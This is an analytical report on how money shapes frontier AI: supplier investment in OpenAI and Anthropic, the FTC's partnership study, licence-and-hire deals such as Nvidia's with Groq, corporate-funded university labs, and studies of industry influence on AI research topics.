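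Amazon and Nvidia, which both sell computing to OpenAI, contributed $80 billion to its round in the first quarter of 2026. That was more than a quarter of the $300 billion that Crunchbase counted as world venture funding that quarter, so the total includes a large sum that did not come from venture firms. Conventional venture firms supplied less than a tenth of OpenAI's round, the largest ever raised. They may have picked OpenAI years earlier, but by 2026 they could not have funded it on their own.

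### How invested money comes back

On the day Amazon announced its investment, OpenAI agreed to buy more computing from it. Axios' *OpenAI, Amazon strike 7-year, $38 billion deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI had already promised Amazon's cloud business $38 billion over seven years. The new agreement adds $100 billion over eight years, according to Amazon, which is therefore due to receive $138 billion in orders from a company in which it is investing $50 billion. OpenAI will use about two gigawatts of computing on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, and Amazon becomes the only outside cloud company that can distribute Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing AI agents. Nvidia's investment came with a similar arrangement, under which OpenAI will use five gigawatts of Nvidia systems, three for running models and two for training them.

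The FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a cloud provider invests $10 billion, and the developer spends it all on computing that costs the provider $6 billion to supply. The provider has then used $6 billion of resources to get shares that would have cost a pension fund $10 billion. A supplier can therefore afford to pay more for the shares than an ordinary investor, which helps explain who paid for OpenAI's round. But the advantage disappears if the provider could have sold the same computing to someone else at full price. When chips are scarce it usually could, and then the investment mainly determines which developer gets them.

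One provider in the FTC study thought it had little to lose, writing that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the equipment or use it itself. That may have been true of the supercomputers of 2024, but it is less convincing at today's scale. Rolfes (2026), in *An Eye on OpenAI*, puts OpenAI's promises to its suppliers at about $1.2 trillion, though some of the underlying figures overlap. He expects its committed spending on computing to rise from $15 billion in 2026 to $80 billion in 2028, when he projects revenue of about $62 billion. OpenAI spent $2.22 for every dollar it earned in the first quarter of 2026. If it could not pay, its suppliers would lose a customer and the value of their shares at the same time, and would have to resell a large amount of computing capacity in a bad market.

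The effect of corporate investment on the number of frontier developers is less clear. Suppliers of computing power have good reason to back more than one, because a single dominant developer could bargain down their prices. Amazon holds stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google has invested in Anthropic while competing with it. Anthropic could hardly have reached the frontier without their money. But a team that no supplier wants to back now has to compete for chips with developers in which the suppliers hold stakes.

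### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law alongside the Justice Department, ordered five companies to hand over documents about three partnerships. Its technology staff published their findings a year later. According to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than Google had invested in it.

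The staff withheld many details to protect trade secrets, so they often report that "at least one" partnership had a feature without saying which. All three partnerships gave the cloud provider a large financial interest in the developer. Providers could have influence even without voting shares. At least one had a right to be consulted by its partner, and at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft sent an observer to OpenAI's board meetings until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for over three years.

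From 2019, Microsoft had the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing. Partnerships also restricted how developers released their models. In at least one, the developer could not launch a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better version for its own customers. These terms limit how far a developer can use its best work to win customers from its investor.

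The providers could also see details of the developers' models, training methods and finances, and in some cases they could test or sell the technology. One provider regarded its partnership as a "bridge" that would teach it to build frontier models, an approach that would eventually add a frontier developer. Elsewhere in the documents, a provider's executives agreed that it made no sense to pay for their own models as well as their partner's. That reasoning keeps out a company that could have afforded to become a frontier developer.

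The staff did not judge whether anyone had broken the law, and their documents stop in September 2024. The documents show what the contracts allowed, but mostly don't show how often the providers used their rights or whether a rival suffered. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) notes that Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from part of the study, and describes the study's significance under the new administration as uncertain.

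Microsoft and OpenAI have since negotiated away the best-known restriction. In October 2025, days before its first large agreement with Amazon, OpenAI gained more freedom to buy computing from other suppliers. Under terms revised in April 2026, it can sell its models through any cloud, although Microsoft keeps the right to launch them first on its own. The terms also cap OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft at a total of $38 billion through 2030, which Rolfes estimates saves OpenAI between $70 billion and $97 billion. A developer can evidently escape terms it accepted from a single supplier once several are competing for its business, though smaller developers may not have that option.

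British regulators opened inquiries into Amazon's and Google's links with Anthropic in 2024 and closed them without action. In the United States, attention has shifted to deals in which a large company hires a start-up's staff and obtains its technology without buying the company.

### Hiring the team without buying the company

In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company pays to use a start-up's technology and hires its founders and often much of its staff. Companies planning a large merger in the United States must notify the authorities first, and the authorities can go to court to stop it. Licence-and-hire deals do not normally require this notice.

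Inflection AI raised $1.3 billion in 2023 and was training its own large models. In March 2024 Microsoft hired its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman to run a new AI division, along with most of Inflection's staff, and paid the company about $650 million. Inflection stopped trying to reach the frontier and turned to software for businesses. The British competition authority found that the hiring amounted to a merger but allowed it. In August 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion in a similar deal with Character.AI, whose founder Noam Shazeer had left Google to start it. Character.AI kept its popular chatbot but dropped out of the frontier race and stopped training its own large models.

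The largest deal so far is between Nvidia and Groq, which designs processors for running models that others have trained. Investors valued Groq at $7 billion before Nvidia approached it. In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence from Groq and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and several other executives. *US investigates Nvidia deal with Groq over possible antitrust violation* (Kitson, 2026) puts the price at $17 billion. Groq still runs its cloud service. By August 2026 Nvidia had a product called Groq 3 LPX in full production, according to a headline listed beside 许's article *规避反垄断审查？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. According to another headline there, Nvidia plans to pay $6 billion to license the models of Poolside, an AI developer, invest a further $1 billion and hire more than 100 of Poolside's staff.

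Critics regard these deals as acquisitions in disguise. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal urged the authorities to investigate several of them, including Groq's, because they combine companies' talent and resources while avoiding merger review. Nvidia replies that Groq's story shows a system that rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers, and that the licence is not exclusive and Groq still exists. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, observes that all of this can be true of a company that can no longer compete as it once did. That seems right, because Groq's ability to produce its next chip depends heavily on the people who left.

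The better argument for the deals is that they make investors more willing to fund new start-ups. As an invented example, suppose a fund thinks that a new lab has a 5% chance of returning fifteen times its money and will otherwise return nothing. The expected return is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 times the investment, so the fund would lose a quarter of its money on average and will not invest. If there is also a 20% chance that a large company pays twice the original investment for the team and a licence, the expected return rises by 0.4 to 1.15, and the fund invests. A start-up that cannot afford its next training run needs an alternative to bankruptcy, and investors who can recover part of their money will take more risks.

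The argument works best if the founders or their investors go on to start something new, but earlier acquisitions often discouraged that. A previous Commission study, summarised by FTC staff, covered 616 purchases that five large technology companies made between 2010 and 2019 without having to report them. More than three-quarters included clauses that stopped founders and key employees from competing. A team that expects to sell to a large company such as Google also has less reason to build something that would threaten it. Investors have kept funding new labs since 2024, which suggests that the deals have not deterred them, but the enormous rise in OpenAI's and Anthropic's valuations also attracted them, and nobody has separated the two effects.

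The Justice Department began looking into the Groq deal soon after Nvidia announced it, and has sent the company a formal request for information. The department would have to show that the deal worked as a merger even though control of Groq never changed hands. If it succeeds, it could seek fines, but Stanciuc considers it unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Ferguson, by then the Commission's chairman, said in January 2026 that his agency was also examining whether companies design such deals to avoid review. Nvidia's more recent $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models, is an ordinary acquisition. The Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over how AI models reach their users, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

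## How corporate-funded university centres work

Technology companies fund AI research at universities as well as investing in start-ups. They spend far less on the universities and get no shares in return. The benefits they do get, and how much say they have over the research, depend on the form of the funding.

### From gifts to joint laboratories

An unrestricted gift is money for a professor or department with no conditions attached. In a membership programme, companies pay a laboratory an annual fee for access to its people and events. A sponsored project is a contract for a particular piece of research, with a budget and a list of results to deliver, and a joint laboratory runs many such projects under shared management. Companies also pay students' tuition and living costs through fellowships, grant computing time, and employ professors who keep their university posts (a joint appointment).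 Contracts vary, but these are the usual terms:

| Form | Who picks the projects | Who owns the results | Who may delay publication | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted gift | The professor or department | The university | Nobody | Goodwill and contacts |
| Membership | The university, except for money that members may direct | The university, which shares results with all members and the public | Nobody | Events, recruiting, visiting posts for its staff |
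| Sponsored project | The professor and the company together | Usually the university, with an option for the company to license them | The company, for one to three months | Answers to a question it cares about |
| Joint laboratory | A committee from both sides | Often both | Either side, briefly | A steady flow of research and a base on campus |
| Student fellowship | The student and supervisor, sometimes with a company mentor | Usually the university | Nobody, unless the student uses company data | Early contact with a possible recruit |
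| Computing grant | The company, by choosing among proposals | Usually the university, often with open-source release | Usually nobody | Users and software for its products |
| Joint appointment | The professor, within the limits of each job | Whichever employer the work was for | The company, for work done there | The professor's expertise and network |

Most of the negotiation is over sponsored projects. Universities usually start from a standard contract. The University of Oregon's (2022) is similar to Georgia Tech's, and much of it concerns intellectual property. The company typically sees a draft paper a month or more before publication. It can ask the professor to remove its confidential data, or to wait while lawyers file a patent application, since in most countries an invention that is already public cannot be patented. It normally cannot forbid publication. Federal research funding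 limits what a company can claim. MIT's *13.1 Intellectual Property* summarises the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, under which universities own the inventions they make with that funding.

A single project can draw on most of these forms at once. *OpenJarvis*, a 2026 paper on running personal AI on people's own devices, acknowledges federal grants, more than twenty companies, cloud credits from Google and a student fellowship from JP Morgan. Google rents out computing, so it helped fund research that could reduce demand for its own services. With so many funders, no single one could easily dictate the work, but outsiders also have little chance of telling which ones influenced it.

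### MIT and IBM

In 2017 IBM promised $240 million over ten years for an AI laboratory at MIT. *IBM Ponies Up $240 Million For Watson Artificial Intelligence Lab at MIT* (Darrow, 2017) reported that companies had sponsored research there before, but none had paid for an entire laboratory. MIT and IBM ran the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab together. Experts from both reviewed each proposal, and a steering committee with equal numbers from each discussed it. The two chairs, MIT's dean of engineering and IBM's vice president for AI, made the final decision, so either side could presumably block a project it disliked. According to MIT, the lab funded 125 of more than 330 proposals, or about 38%, in its first four years.

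Other companies could join through IBM. By 2021 seven, including Samsung and Wells Fargo, had added $30 million. According to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *2021-2022 Annual Report* (2022), members got licences to selected inventions, projects built around their own data and problems, engineers to make prototypes, and help with recruiting MIT students. One member wanted to automate quality inspections but could not afford to train a separate model for each of hundreds of product lines. The lab developed a method that needed 70% less training data, and the member was testing it on site 16 months later.

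MIT and IBM jointly own what the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab produces, and IBM may use it in its products, according to CIOL, a technology news site. Most of it is also public. By 2026 the lab had funded over 210 projects and more than 500 students and postdoctoral researchers, whose work had led to over 1,500 papers but only 61 patent disclosures, by its own count. The lab's directors wrote in the *2023-2024 Annual Report* (2025) that a significant part of its research had improved IBM's Granite language models and related products. IBM also benefits from the published work because its researchers co-write the papers and know how to use the results before anyone else reads them.

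IBM's $240 million overstates how much reaches professors. It averages $24 million a year, but the lab spent $9.4 million in the academic year 2020–21, of which $8.1 million went on research in MIT's departments. The $240 million therefore probably includes the salaries and computers of IBM's own staff.

On 29 April 2026, MIT and IBM relaunched their lab as the MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab and added quantum computing to its work, according to the MIT Schwarzman College of Computing. Its first *Call for Proposals* offered $150,000 to $300,000 per project for one year. Every proposal needed a lead researcher from MIT and another from IBM, so a professor whose idea interests nobody at IBM cannot apply. The old lab also funded projects for several years, but a doctoral student who starts on one of the new grants will need more funding, from IBM or elsewhere, long before finishing.

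David Cox, who directs the lab for IBM, told IBM Research that the lab's early work was more speculative and covered many technologies, while its research now reflects the success of generative AI. He said the lab still makes contrarian bets. IBM may have had little to do with the change, since most of the field turned to language models in the same years.

### Berkeley's shared programme

BAIR, the AI laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, runs the Open Research Commons, whose member companies pay fees and work with graduate students on joint projects. In November 2020 the members were Alibaba, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Samsung. Under BAIR's terms, students lead the design of projects, and their home departments must approve the research before it starts. The university and the company share intellectual property equally. No company gets exclusive rights to work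 done on campus, and BAIR expects researchers to publish their results and release their code.

Facebook described the selection of projects differently. Facebook AI (2019) planned up to eight projects a year for five years, each with a student, a professor and a Facebook researcher. A committee of Facebook scientists would identify the projects. Both accounts can be true if students design projects and Facebook picks which ones to join. But students who know that Facebook scientists make the selection have a reason to design projects those scientists will like.

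Jitendra Malik, who helped set up the partnership, was both a founding director of BAIR and a research director at Facebook. He said it would give Berkeley's researchers computing power and interesting problems with special kinds of data. A professor who works for both a university and a company can arrange such access quickly because he knows what each has to offer, but he also has to judge what is good for the university while the company pays him.

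A professor has more chances of finding support for an idea at a centre with several member companies than at a laboratory with one. As an invented example, suppose each company has a 25% chance of supporting a given idea. If six companies decide independently, the chance that at least one supports it is 1 − 0.75⁶, or about 82%. AI companies tend to want similar things, so the true advantage is smaller, and extra members don't help an idea that none of them likes.

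The Commons outlasted Facebook's original five-year plan. Clarifai (2024), which sells AI software to businesses, announced that November that it had joined.

### Grants of computing and software

OpenAI launched the NextGenAI consortium in March 2025 with 15 institutions, including Harvard, Oxford and the Boston Public Library. It committed $50 million in research grants, computing and access to its models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing NextGenAI* (2025). That averages $3.3 million per institution, and the total is 0.04% of the $122 billion OpenAI raised a year later. Harvard and Boston Children's Hospital planned to use the money to diagnose rare diseases faster, and Oxford planned to transcribe old texts from its main library. The University of Michigan could use its funding to buy computing from any provider, according to *U-M, OpenAI launch partnership to expand AI research*, so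 the money ties it to a supplier less than cloud credits would.

OpenAI's announcement does not cover who owns the results or who may review papers. But most of the projects it describes apply AI to medicine, teaching or libraries, so NextGenAI probably does more to create users of OpenAI's products than to influence how anyone builds models. MIT is an exception, because students and staff there could use the money to train their own models.

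Amazon's Build on Trainium programme, which began in November 2024, is much closer to the work of frontier developers. Amazon put up $110 million for universities to develop model designs and software on its Trainium chips, and built a cluster of 40,000 chips for this work. Partner universities can get up to $11 million in credits, and other researchers can apply for grants of up to $500,000, according to Data Phoenix, a technology newsletter. Amazon chooses among the proposals. Researchers publish papers and Amazon asks them to release their code, CIO Dive reported. The first participants came from Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley.

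Amazon can profit from this research without owning the results or keeping them secret, because open software helps it sell its Trainium chips. Most AI researchers write software for Nvidia's chips, so a rival chip is hard to sell until it has good software tools. Each free library that a university releases for Trainium makes the chip more useful to Amazon's customers, and graduates who know the chip well are more valuable to companies that use it.

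### Why universities accept

Universities cannot buy as much computing power as companies do. Stanford's shared Marlowe computer, also used for *OpenJarvis*, opened with 248 Nvidia H100 processors. A frontier cluster of 100,000 processors has about 400 times as many.

Even national facilities are small by comparison. The US National Science Foundation is paying $457 million for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility at the University of Texas at Austin, which researchers in many sciences will share. Rolfes estimates that OpenAI has committed to spend about $15 billion on computing in 2026, so the facility costs about as much as OpenAI spends in 11 days. At $30,000 to $50,000 per processor, $457 million would buy 9,000 to 15,000 processors, at most 15% of one frontier cluster. The actual number is lower because the money also pays for ordinary scientific computing.

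Corporate grants do not close this gap either. NextGenAI's $50 million would cover a little over one day of OpenAI's computing. But researchers often need many chips for a short time to test an idea, and grants help most with that. If an hour on one chip costs $2, a $500,000 grant buys 250,000 hours, enough to run about 29 chips for a year or 1,000 chips for about ten days. A laboratory that owned 1,000 chips would struggle to pay for them during the rest of the year.

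Cox, who taught at Harvard before joining IBM, says the cost of research was already making AI an industry-dominated field when he was at Harvard, and that the problem has since grown far worse. He also argues that a model ten times smaller can match a large one about a year later. If he is right, a university can study last year's abilities on much cheaper machines, though it can seldom be the first to see a new ability. IBM sells small models, so Cox has a reason to stress how well they do.

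Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, welcomed Amazon's chips, but in NYU Tandon's *Amazon Puts $110M Into Academic Generative AI Research* he urged academics to use their freedom to work on narrow, experimental or odd ideas that companies could not sell to investors. A professor who follows that advice needs less computing, but will also find it harder to win a grant from a company that wants ideas it can sell.

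### Stanford's rules on independence

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) takes money from companies and also publishes statistics about them. Founding members pay $5 million a year for three years. Stanford HAI's *HAI Founding Members Program* lets them direct $1.155 million of this each year, about 23%, to research and other activities that match their own AI priorities. They can also send researchers to Stanford and assign mentors to doctoral students. Stanford HAI (2022), an earlier version of the offer, gave members "research tokens" worth $85,000 each to spend on projects that fitted their corporate agendas.

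HAI's *Fundraising Policy* forbids donors to dictate research topics or decide whether research can be published. A sponsor that supplies confidential data may read the results before publication, but only to point out accidental disclosures. The institute seeks money from five kinds of source, including government and foundations, so that it does not depend on one. It says no outside body sets its research agenda.

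These rules are strict about publication, but they let donors influence topics by restricting a gift to one area or even one project. If a professor has ten good ideas and no money to pursue them, a company that funds three determines which three the professor will work on, even though it hasn't dictated any of them. Most government and foundation grants have a similar effect, so the important question is whether companies as a group prefer different topics from other funders.

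Stanford's separate AI Lab asks less of its professors and offers companies less control. Members of its affiliates programme pay $250,000 a year in unrestricted support and get invitations, recruiting opportunities and, for an extra fee, a place for a visiting researcher. When The Stanford Daily, a student newspaper, asked 18 of the lab's faculty about the programme, none would discuss it, and some did not know it existed. Those who did not know about it could not have been tailoring their work to please its members, though some of the others may have declined to talk because they found the subject awkward.

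HAI publishes the AI Index, which reported the 89% fall in AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. Business Data Solutions' *Stanford HAI* lists Google, OpenAI, the National Science Foundation and the foundation Open Philanthropy among the supporters of the 2025 edition. Companies that want more visas could use a figure like that, but there is no sign that any of them influenced it. Supporters are more likely to affect what the index measures than to make it publish false numbers, and readers can check its figures on migration and models against other sources.

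### The case for company money

Some of this research helps developers with no connection to the company that paid for it. At the MIT-IBM lab, Song Han and Chuang Gan worked on SmoothQuant and AWQ, techniques that compress a language model by storing its numbers less precisely. In one case, the techniques cut a model's memory use to a quarter and tripled its speed without making it perform worse. IBM wanted models that businesses could run cheaply, but the methods are public, so start-ups and other universities can use them too. The methods lower the cost of running a model more than the cost of training one, so they do more to help small companies compete for customers than to help anyone build a frontier model.

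Han's group might have done the research without the company. Another funder might have supported such promising work, and $300,000 pays for only one or two doctoral students for a year after university overheads. A company's support is more likely to be essential when research needs something only a company has. No government grant would have supplied the factory images for the inspection project, and few universities could have assembled 40,000 AI chips.

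NextGenAI's members can send requests to OpenAI's models and study the answers, but this access does not let them inspect the models' internals or see how OpenAI trained them. A researcher who wants to know why a frontier model behaves as it does usually needs a job at the developer or a special agreement with it.

Open publication is the best protection against a company using a university to get ahead of its rivals. Any competitor can copy a method that fits in a paper, such as AWQ, within weeks. Publication is less effective at sharing what people learn by doing the research together, including which experiments failed and which students were good at the work. Only companies with staff on the project learn those things, and they can offer the students jobs before other employers have met them.

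## Whether industry money changes what researchers study

Companies rarely dictate topics to the professors they fund, but they choose which projects to support, make many of the tools researchers use and hold data nobody else has, and any of these can steer a field. Several teams have counted papers, topics and citations to see whether this happens. The counts are fairly good evidence that company-backed research differs from other research, but much weaker evidence that the money caused the difference.

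### Routes of influence

Industry money affects what researchers study most directly when companies choose which projects to fund, as when IBM or Amazon selects among proposals. According to *The tech industry controls CS conference funding. What are the dangers?* (2022), an article from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, companies sponsor laboratories, professorships, doctoral programmes and conferences, and 84% of computer science professors receive at least some industry money. That money could be one small gift or funding for a whole laboratory, so the figure gives little indication of how much any professor depends on it.

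Industry's benchmarks and tools also influence researchers who take no company money. A benchmark is a standard test on which researchers compare their models, such as a set of images to label. A higher score is an easy way to show progress, so whoever creates a popular benchmark influences what thousands of people try to improve. Eastwood's *Study*, an article for MIT's business school, quotes Nur Ahmed, who researches industry's role in AI and expects postdoctoral researchers to follow industry's lead if its benchmarks prevail. Many academics also write their models in PyTorch or TensorFlow, free software from Meta and Google. This saves universities much work, but the software suits the kinds of model its makers want to build.

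Researchers may also change what they study before any company is involved. A doctoral student who expects grants and jobs to go to people who study language models has a good reason to study them too. This kind of industry influence is the hardest to measure because it leaves no record of payment.

Companies have more obvious power over access to models and data. To learn how a chatbot affects its users, a researcher needs records of real conversations, and only the company has them. Social media researchers faced the same problem earlier. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that most platforms gave academics extensive access to data in the mid-2010s but have since restricted it.

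Control over publication matters most inside companies. University contracts usually allow only a short delay in publication, but company scientists generally need approval to publish. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that Google fired Timnit Gebru after she refused to retract a paper on problems with large language models. Google described her departure as a resignation.

Companies can also influence results through study design. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the standards that Meta's researchers applied to good and bad effects of its platforms. In a study of benefits to well-being, they accepted p-values below 0.1, meaning that a result at least that large would occur less than 10% of the time if there were no real effect. They used a stricter standard in studies of the 2020 US election conducted jointly with academics. Votes for Donald Trump appeared to fall by 2.6% among people who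 left the platform, with a p-value of 0.015, but correcting for the number of things tested raised this to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect. The correction was good practice, but a company that uses a looser standard in its studies of benefits will find more benefits than harms, even if every number is accurate.

### Company money in the acknowledgements

Authors usually thank their funders at the end of a paper. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used these acknowledgements to look for company funding in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They took the funders' names from Scopus, a large database of publications. One person checked the most frequent names and identified 216 companies. Software then matched rarer names to that list.

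Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Work on language accounted for 31% of the company-funded papers and computer vision for 27%. The papers from 2018 to 2022 also differed in how often other researchers cited them:

| Funding acknowledged | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | h-index | h-index ÷ papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 570 | 12% |
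| Public or non-profit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 893 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 380 | 2% |

Gnewuch and Ruas conclude from the last column that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other two groups. That exaggerates the gap, because the threshold for each group was its own h-index, the largest number h for which h of its papers have at least h citations each. A company-funded paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact, whereas a publicly funded one needed 893.

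Dividing the h-index by the number of papers also favours small groups. Suppose a group has 100 papers and its kth most cited paper has 400/k citations, so the first has 400 and the second has 200. Its h-index is 20, or 20% of its papers. If we add three exact copies of every paper, the group has 400 equally good papers, but its h-index rises only to 40, or 10% of its papers.

The median is a fairer comparison, and by that measure company-funded papers still received about twice as many citations as publicly funded ones. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest some reasons unrelated to control over topics. Companies recruit people who already have large networks, and a paper that introduces a widely used tool such as PyTorch collects citations from the tool's users. The correlation they report between funding type and citations is also weak, at 0.133. They take this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3%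 of the variation, but the correct share is the square of the correlation, or about 1.8%.

Company-funded papers also tended to cite each other, but only slightly more than expected. Gnewuch and Ruas calculated the share of citations that went to company-funded work for company-funded, publicly funded and unfunded papers. The share for company-funded papers was about 2 percentage points above the average of the three. Publicly funded and unfunded papers favoured their own kind even more, so company-funded research was the least insular of the three by this measure.

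The differences in the subject and age of cited works were also small. Company-funded papers gave 77% of their citations to the ten most-cited fields, compared with 75% for publicly funded papers and 72% for unfunded ones. Gnewuch and Ruas appear to have chosen the ten fields that company-funded papers cited most, which would by itself produce some of that gap. The works cited in company-funded papers were on average about three months newer than those cited in unfunded papers.

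The company share is a lower bound because authors sometimes leave out a funder and may not mention borrowed computing or early access to a model. A paper by Google's own staff may list no funder and so probably counts as unfunded. Gnewuch and Ruas also left out NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, because they could not match it in Scopus, and used a smaller conference instead.

The measured share is a lower bound, so companies paid for at least a tenth of the research at these conferences around 2020. It is less reliable for trends, since it can rise if authors name their funders more consistently and fall if companies send fewer papers to conferences. The data also stop in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. NextGenAI, Build on Trainium and most of the investment in frontier developers came later, and their effect on research could be much larger or of a different kind.

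### Have topics narrowed?

Industry looks far more prominent when researchers count authors instead of funders. Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson published such a count in 2023, which Eastwood summarises. They found at least one company co-author on 38% of papers at leading AI conferences in 2020, up from 22% in 2000. By 2021 companies were building 96% of the largest models. On a set of 20 benchmarks, companies working alone or with universities had held the best result 91% of the time since 2020, compared with 62% before 2017. These figures show that companies were doing much of the leading work, but not whether other people changed their research in response.

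Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, directly measured how varied AI research topics were from year to year. They used software to sort the words in AI papers from a large public archive into 557 usable topics. One of their measures is the HHI, with topics in place of companies. The HHI doesn't account for how similar the topics are, so a field split equally between two kinds of language model scores 5,000, the same as a field split equally between language models and automated theorem proving.

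They therefore added a second measure, which multiplies the shares of each pair of topics by the distance between them and adds up the results. Topics count as close if they often appear in the same papers. If the two kinds of language model are 0.1 apart and language models and theorem proving are 0.9 apart, the second field scores nine times as high as the first. A third measure uses only the distances, not the number of papers on each topic.

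On the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017. The third levelled off earlier in most versions. The results were broadly similar when Klinger and colleagues changed the definition of AI, used different software to find the topics and took the same number of papers from each year. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than purely academic ones. The company papers concentrated on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data, and dealt less with other methods, ethical and social questions, and applications such as health.

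Company money alone does not explain when research narrowed. The companies' share of this work almost doubled over the decade, but diversity rose during the first half. Klinger and colleagues describe another cause. The processors that made deep learning practical came from the video games industry. Once the method worked, it attracted investment, which paid for more data and better software and so made the method more attractive still. Professors would have been drawn to it even without grants from Google. The study ends in 2020, before most of the field turned to large language models, so it cannot show how narrow research is now.

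AI papers written jointly by companies and universities are closer in topic to company research than to academic research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examines about 9,250 AI papers that came with code. About 80% had only academic or other public-sector authors, 15% had mixed teams and 5% had only company authors. The academic papers covered more topics, even when Houssard compared equal-sized samples from each group. The mixed teams' topics resembled those of the companies, which he takes as a sign that a single industry author can pull a project towards industry's interests. Another possible explanation is that academics who already share those interests are more likely to find company co-authors.

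The concern is greatest when researchers study the companies themselves. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argued that technology companies use their funding of academics to influence academic and public debate, as the tobacco industry did. According to Gnewuch and Ruas, Abdalla and Abdalla found that 59% of papers on ethics and society in top AI journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. Gnewuch and Ruas also cite a 2022 paper on the values that machine-learning research promotes, in which Abeba Birhane and colleagues reported that large technology companies were increasingly present among the research's funders.

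A financial tie does not show that the tie changed an author's conclusions. There is better evidence of such an effect in medicine. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite findings that studies funded by drug or device makers report higher effectiveness, and that reviewers with soda industry funding are much more likely to find no clear link between sugar and obesity. A similar test for AI would compare the conclusions of authors with and without ties on the same question, such as whether a particular model is biased.

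### What researchers say about it

Interviews can reveal whether researchers anticipate what funders want, which a list of funders can't show. For *A study of industry influence in the field of AI research*, Berman, Williams and Cohen (2024) interviewed 90 academics between May 2022 and March 2023. The academics came from six university AI networks, two each in the United States, Britain and Australia. The researchers asked about research goals, careers and funding, and sorted the answers into themes.

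Most of the influence they describe is indirect. Public research funders and university managers want research with a visible "impact", which in practice often means applied work with partners outside the university. An academic who can bring in a company is therefore more likely to win a public grant or a promotion. Academics in insecure jobs also feel pressure to stay on good terms with industry because they may need to move there. One humanities scholar described building "a research agenda that could get funded" instead of following purely intellectual interests.

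Some of the academics had changed their research to suit companies. Others kept their topics but described them in terms that would attract companies, so changes in abstracts may overstate changes in the research itself. Several worried more about companies losing interest in their research than about companies controlling it. Many also described success much as a technology firm would, as the use of their methods in many settings.

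If this is right, replacing company money with public money would not remove the influence as long as the public money rewards partnerships with companies. The interviews are better evidence that these pressures exist than of how common they are. Berman and colleagues do not report how many of the 90 interviewees held each view, and they found some interviewees through others, who may think alike. Most of the interviews also took place before the rush into generative AI.

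### Safety after release

A developer can test before release whether a model follows instructions, deceives its testers or helps with dangerous tasks. Other problems appear only after release, such as people coming to depend on a chatbot or a hospital relying on wrong answers. In *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Chesterman and Loy (2026) cite another team's finding that corporate safety research favours pre-release questions over the study of these later problems.

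In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) examined more than six million peer-reviewed articles and found that companies' research on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI is narrow.

Companies have a reason to avoid research that could document harm to their customers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe allegations to the US Congress by four Meta employees, who said that the company had deleted evidence of risks to children using its virtual reality products and that its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected children's privacy.

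But the gap could have more innocent explanations. Testing an unreleased model requires only the model and some computers, while studying real use requires access to private conversations and may take years. Companies also monitor their products after release without publishing the results, so counts of published papers miss some of this work. Early tests may also deserve extra effort, because it is better to find a dangerous ability before millions of people can use it.

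Universities would normally fill the gap in research on what happens to AI users, but they lack the conversation records. A company grant that includes access to a model lets a professor run more tests of the kind companies already run, but it helps much less with studying what happened to users.

### Who writes the papers that others cite

Academics still write most AI research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 68.1% of AI publications in 2024 to academia, 12.4% to government institutions and 11.5% to industry. Industry's share was about 25% in the United States. These figures exclude publications whose authors' employers are unknown. That group may be large, since the database had no country for 39% of that year's publications.

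University research also appears to be more original than company research, at least in language processing. In *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) compared 17,783 papers and 25,305 patents in that field from 2000 to 2022. They used software to identify the methods, tools, datasets and performance measures in each document and estimate how different they were in meaning. A document scored as novel if it combined many very different items. Academic papers and patents scored higher than those from companies. Companies stood out mainly in combinations that involved datasets, and working with a company did little to make academics' papers more novel. These scores don't measure quality, since an unusual combination can be a bad idea, but they do suggest that academics were not just copying companies.

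The share of publications is weak evidence of influence, because a student's workshop paper counts as much as a widely read one. Stanford HAI's list of the 100 most-cited AI publications from each year is better evidence. Industry accounted for 17 of them in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only six in 2024.

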